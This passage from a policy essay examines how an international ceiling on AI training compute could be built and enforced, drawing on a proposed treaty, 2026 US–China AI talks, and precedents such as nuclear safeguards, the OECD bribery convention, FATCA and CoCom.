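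The treaty's advantages depend heavily on both the United States and China joining. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not restrain anyone else, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that AI is moving too fast for a treaty. Developers might train the models it was meant to prevent before governments sign it. Scher and colleagues propose that governments start by sharing information and add limits later. Governments could also prepare inspections before they agree on a ceiling. Both steps would shorten the delay, but a limit on training would still come too late to prevent any dangerous models that developers trained in the meantime.

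A country could also cheat in secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But about 325 H100s could reach a ceiling of 10^24 operations in 90 days, and a hidden site with 10,000 could do about 30 times as much in that time. A run of 10^27 operations would be very hard to conceal because it would need about 325,000 H100s for the same period.

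Scher and colleagues would guard against secret training projects by registering every large cluster, tracking new chips from the factory and offering asylum to whistleblowers. These measures should make a secret project riskier for everyone involved, but they cannot rule one out, especially in a country where the government controls the police and the records. Without a treaty, however, a rival can train openly at any scale, so an imperfect treaty that kept hidden projects small could leave both sides safer than no treaty at all.

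Even an honest member could leave quickly, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. The largest data centres could then complete a frontier-scale training run within weeks. Destroying the world's AI chips would give other countries far more time to react, perhaps a decade, but it would end existing AI services. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time to keep those services.

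A harder problem is that the countries with the most to lose would have to sign first. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so an equal ceiling would cost its companies the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead, the industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspectors might learn secrets. They reply that a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade any government. Leaders who believed that estimate would have a strong reason to sign, but Scher and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

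### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China now hold official talks on AI, but they have announced nothing on limits to training. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious.

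*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical, but the American version used "super intelligence" where the Chinese version used "AI". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

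In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

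Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep to it while training models of any size.

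The United Nations has a wider membership but no mandate to negotiate a ceiling on training compute. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can exchange views. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel could assess evidence about large training runs, and a government could raise the subject in the dialogue, but neither body can impose a limit or send inspectors.

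The US–China talks are closer to what a training limit would need, because the two governments could use them to notify each other of very large training runs. Neither has announced a plan to do so. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

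## Could one country's rule grow into a shared regime?

Some international rules began with one country's law rather than a treaty. In nuclear supply, bribery, banking and Cold War trade, the United States first used its own law to influence conduct abroad, and other governments later agreed on common rules.

| Field | American rule | Common rule | Does the common rule bind the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
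| Nuclear supply | Bilateral agreements under a 1954 law | International inspection rules, 1961; suppliers' guidelines, 1975 | As a supplier, but it keeps its weapons |
| Bribery | 1977 law | 1997 convention | Yes |
| Bank accounts | 2010 law | 2014 reporting standard | No |
| Strategic exports | 1948 licensing of exports to Europe | CoCom, 1949 to 1994; Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Yes, as an exporter |

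### How nuclear inspections changed hands

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States could supply reactors and fuel only to countries that had signed an agreement about their use. At first, American inspectors checked compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, could have replaced them, but supplier countries disagreed about how intrusive its inspections should be and many buyers had misgivings.

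The decisive step came in 1961, when the IAEA adopted its first common rules for inspections. The United States could then ask its partners to accept the agency's inspectors in place of American ones, and the Kennedy administration generally tried to persuade them rather than pressure them. Japan, the United States and the agency signed an agreement to make this change on 23 September 1963, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963). Britain and Japan made a similar change, recorded in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1968). So when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the agency already had rules and experience to build on.

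BIS could hand its checks on licensed data centres in Singapore to an international body. The body would first need published rules, so that Singapore knew what it was consenting to.

Inspections did not stop India from using a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make plutonium for a nuclear test in May 1974. The test led US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to bring the main nuclear exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear powers and agreed to join only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The Soviet Union was also a founding member.

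Deciding by consensus brought France in but made the rules weaker and slower to change. The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed, and resumed only after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1978 the United States began requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities as a condition of its cooperation agreements. The group adopted a similar condition for exports in 1992 but exempted India in 2008, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. It now has 48 members but no formal way to enforce its guidelines.

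American nuclear agreements also resemble the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), these agreements generally require a buyer to get US approval before reprocessing fuel, including material produced in a reactor that the United States supplied. The same conditions apply to facilities built with sensitive American technology. The important difference is that the buyer's government accepts these conditions before the sale.

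The comparison is weaker on what each rule is meant to control. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, whereas a developer can copy a trained model and send it anywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, while the United States and China worry most about each other's AI.

Non-nuclear countries complained that inspections burdened only them. In 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and an agreement took effect in 1980. The offer excluded facilities with direct national security significance and did not limit American weapons. An AI training limit that applied equally to the United States would be a much larger concession, because it would restrict the country's most advanced developers.

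### Bribery and the wish for a level field

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments. The law made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Their European competitors faced no such law at home, and some could deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

American companies therefore wanted competitors to face the same restriction. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. After years of American lobbying and several European corruption scandals, governments signed a convention in December 1997. Each member has to outlaw foreign bribery and let other members review its laws and enforcement.

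If Congress capped training by American developers, they would have a similar reason to lobby for a cap abroad. They face no such cap at present, so they have little reason to seek a common limit. China has not joined the bribery convention, but American companies can tolerate some competitors that pay bribes more easily than a government could tolerate a rival training much larger models.

The convention also depends on national prosecutors. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law, and prosecutors resumed it that June under narrower guidelines. The United States remained a party to the convention throughout.

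### A tax standard without the United States

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans to the US tax authority. A bank that refused could lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Like the FDPR, the law used foreign companies' dependence on the United States to make them comply.

Many banks could not report directly without breaking privacy laws at home. In 2012 the United States and five European governments announced a plan for banks to report to their own tax authorities, which would pass the information on. More than 100 jurisdictions eventually made agreements to implement FATCA. Once governments had systems for collecting the information, they could also exchange it with one another. The OECD approved a common standard for these exchanges in 2014, and over 100 jurisdictions, including China, have adopted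 it.

Data centres could report customers' computing use in the same way. A German cloud company would report to a German regulator under German law, and the regulator would share the figures with other members. The company would no longer have to choose between a foreign agency's demand and its own government's rules. But unlike a bank, which knows an account's balance, a data centre operator may not know what its customer is computing.

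The United States never joined the common standard and continues to rely on FATCA. France and Germany can still exchange bank records without U.S. participation, but a training limit would be much less effective without the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

### CoCom and its weaker successor

The United States began licensing most exports to Europe in 1948, partly to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. The next year, it set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) with several allies. Western Europe depended on American aid, which Congress threatened in 1951 to withdraw from countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc. The allies also shared many American fears about Soviet military power.

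CoCom operated without a treaty. Its members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and each could veto another's request to sell a listed good to a target country. The United States also kept its own controls, so CoCom membership did not protect its European allies from the 1982 pipeline sanctions.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members no longer agreed that they needed such strict controls. They dissolved CoCom in March 1994 and joined Russia and others in founding the Wassenaar Arrangement. Unlike CoCom's members, Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's exports. A member can approve a sale that another has refused, although it may have to report the sale.

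CoCom is the closest precedent for allied chip controls because it also restricted exports of advanced equipment from a few countries. But it did not limit what members could do with their own computers, and the countries it targeted had no reason to accept its rules. A training limit modelled on CoCom alone would have both problems.

### Trade as the penalty for staying out

A treaty can give outsiders a reason to join by restricting trade with them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Similarly, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

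*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a broader form of certification, in which a new organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. In one version, national regulators would license developers and training runs above 10^24 operations, as well as data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. The data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would inspect their own companies, which should help protect trade secrets. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to carry out inspections for them.

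Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries chips. Each certified country might have to write these restrictions into law to keep its own certificate. The penalty would apply by default, and certified countries would need to act together to stop it. By contrast, countries usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each may hope that another will take on the burden.

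The export ban looks easier to enforce than the import ban, because a customs officer cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car. Certification could also miss violations that a government wants to hide. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their proposal, so a country could move a prohibited training run into its defence ministry.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start a system for certifying countries and use trade to draw others in. They also consider letting a leading country such as the United States monitor foreign companies directly, but expect that to be controversial. Direct monitoring would make certification less valuable, since a certified country's companies might still have to admit American inspectors.

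### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a regime that would start with the United States and its democratic allies, which together provide more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and deny high-risk systems to non-members. Export controls would work much as they did under CoCom, with procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. International experts and other members would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to advanced chips.

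Sharing benefits would help poorer countries accept the burden of regulation. Members could offer them money or cheap access to models or computing capacity. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the regime and keep the chips or model weights it had received. Providing computing power over a network would reduce that risk, since the supplier could cut off access, but it would also make the recipient dependent on the supplier.

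Access to technology can bring unlikely partners together. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Their joining does not show that either country would accept a limit on its own AI training.

The coalition would have more difficulty with China. O'Keefe acknowledges that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China could join. The plan also works best if private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith, which becomes less likely as governments come to see AI as a military asset.

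### A worked example

A mixed design could combine the allied coalition with common inspections. Suppose the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands agree to cap each training run at 10^27 operations, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra took. They would leave membership open to any country that accepted the same terms, and the system would work as follows:

1. **The limit.** Each member makes it illegal to train above the ceiling on its territory, including for military use. Congress would have to pass the American law.
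2. **The checks.** Members register every site with more than 5,000 H100-equivalents and accept the same inspections. Mixed teams visit sites in Texas as often as comparable ones in South Korea.
3. **Customer accounts.** Providers report each customer's chip-hours and owners to their national regulator, which sends the totals to a shared office.
4. **Licensing.** Members trade chips freely after notifying the shared office. Before selling large numbers to an outsider, a member circulates the application, and a two-thirds majority can block the sale.
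5. **Foreign-made goods.** BIS stops applying FDPR licence requirements to trade among members. It uses the FDPR against outsiders only under the common licensing policy.

The customer accounts would address companies renting small numbers of chips from many providers. Even at full speed and 8-bit precision, a run of 10^27 operations needs about 140 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s running for a year. The office could therefore concentrate on customers whose combined use approached this total, provided it could tell when several companies had the same owner.

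Members would seldom need the FDPR, because Taiwanese law could control the first export of most AI chips, and Japanese, Dutch and South Korean law could control shipments of chipmaking machines and memory. The FDPR would serve mainly as a backstop when an outsider resold chips or a factory outside the group used American equipment. This would reduce the legal objections to American jurisdiction, but they would still apply in those cases.

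A country outside the regime could still buy large numbers of chips if it allowed inspections where it installed them. Members would be attaching conditions to a sale, without claiming a general right to regulate training in that country. Shared audits would also ease the burden on BIS.

Taiwan's status would complicate the agreement, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and the group could use a similar formula. China would probably still object, which would make it harder to bring it in later.

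### If a member cheats

Suppose a member country with a million H100-equivalents secretly helps a company train a model with 2×10^27 operations, twice the ceiling. Finishing in 90 days would take about 650,000 H100-equivalents, or 65% of the country's computing power. The government would have to falsify the records of most of its large data centres, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing.

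The same run would be much easier to hide in the United States. If the country keeps its recent share of about 72% of the world's AI computing power, it will have about 36 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the run would use less than 2% of them. Equal inspection rules would therefore give other members less confidence in American compliance than the United States would have in theirs. To give equal confidence, inspectors would have to visit American data centres more often or account for the centres' computing time more precisely.

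A cheating country could also use unregistered sites. If each site held fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, the country would need more than 65 linked sites to complete a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to spread their training this way once an agreement bans large runs, and suggest that inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres.

CoCom shows how late members can discover a violation. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The case became public only in 1987, after an insider at a Japanese trading company had reported it. Japan then strengthened its export laws, but the Soviet navy already had the machines.

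Under the mixed design, members could stop selling chips to the cheating country without giving it a vote on the penalty. The country would keep its existing chips, but if it bought no more while the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, its share of the total would fall by 60% in one year and 84% in two. This decline should deter a country that wants to stay competitive, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Members might also spare a useful ally, as the nuclear suppliers did when they exempted India.

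### If an outsider makes its own chips

The design would work best against a country with no chip industry, such as Brazil. Brazil could build a large cluster by accepting inspections, or try to assemble one from smuggled or less advanced chips. It would gain little from refusing inspections unless it wanted to exceed the ceiling.

China has other options. It could probably exceed 10^27 operations with its own chips while members held their developers back. Members could stop supplying China, but they could not take away the computing power it already has, and reaching a fixed ceiling takes a smaller share of the world's chips each year.

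The members could include a clause that lifts the ceiling if an outsider exceeds it. This would protect them from falling behind, but it would end the limit just when a rival was training larger models. They would also need to agree on what evidence would trigger the clause, because a government that wanted to escape the ceiling could exaggerate what China had done.

Bringing China in would offer more lasting protection. The Soviet Union helped found the nuclear suppliers' group during the Cold War, though it had more to gain from restricting other countries than from staying out. Members could offer China advanced chips and access to inspections of American data centres in return for the same access in China. Shared licensing would be harder, since the United States would be reluctant to give China a vote on sales to American allies. China could instead take part in the limit and inspections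 while the original members kept their licensing arrangement.

### If the United States leaves

An American withdrawal would do the most damage. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key country left a system that requires members to punish outsiders, it could set off a cascade of departures. A twelve-month notice period would give the other members some warning if inspectors stayed until it ended, but an American president could stop cooperating immediately.

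The remaining members would be very unlikely to treat the United States as the design requires them to treat other outsiders. They have the means to retaliate, since Taiwan could withhold AI chips, the Netherlands lithography machines, and South Korea memory. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, and all three countries' companies need American technology. The United States could also use the FDPR against them.

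Writing the American limit into a statute would make withdrawal harder because only Congress could repeal it, though a president might still neglect to enforce it. Members could also keep the registry outside the United States and give each member a complete copy. The registry could then survive an American withdrawal, just as countries exchange tax information without the United States. The limit itself would have much less effect without the United States. Since 2022 the United States and China have together received about 82% of new AI computing power, so even if every country except those two joined, the limit would cover less than a fifth of it.
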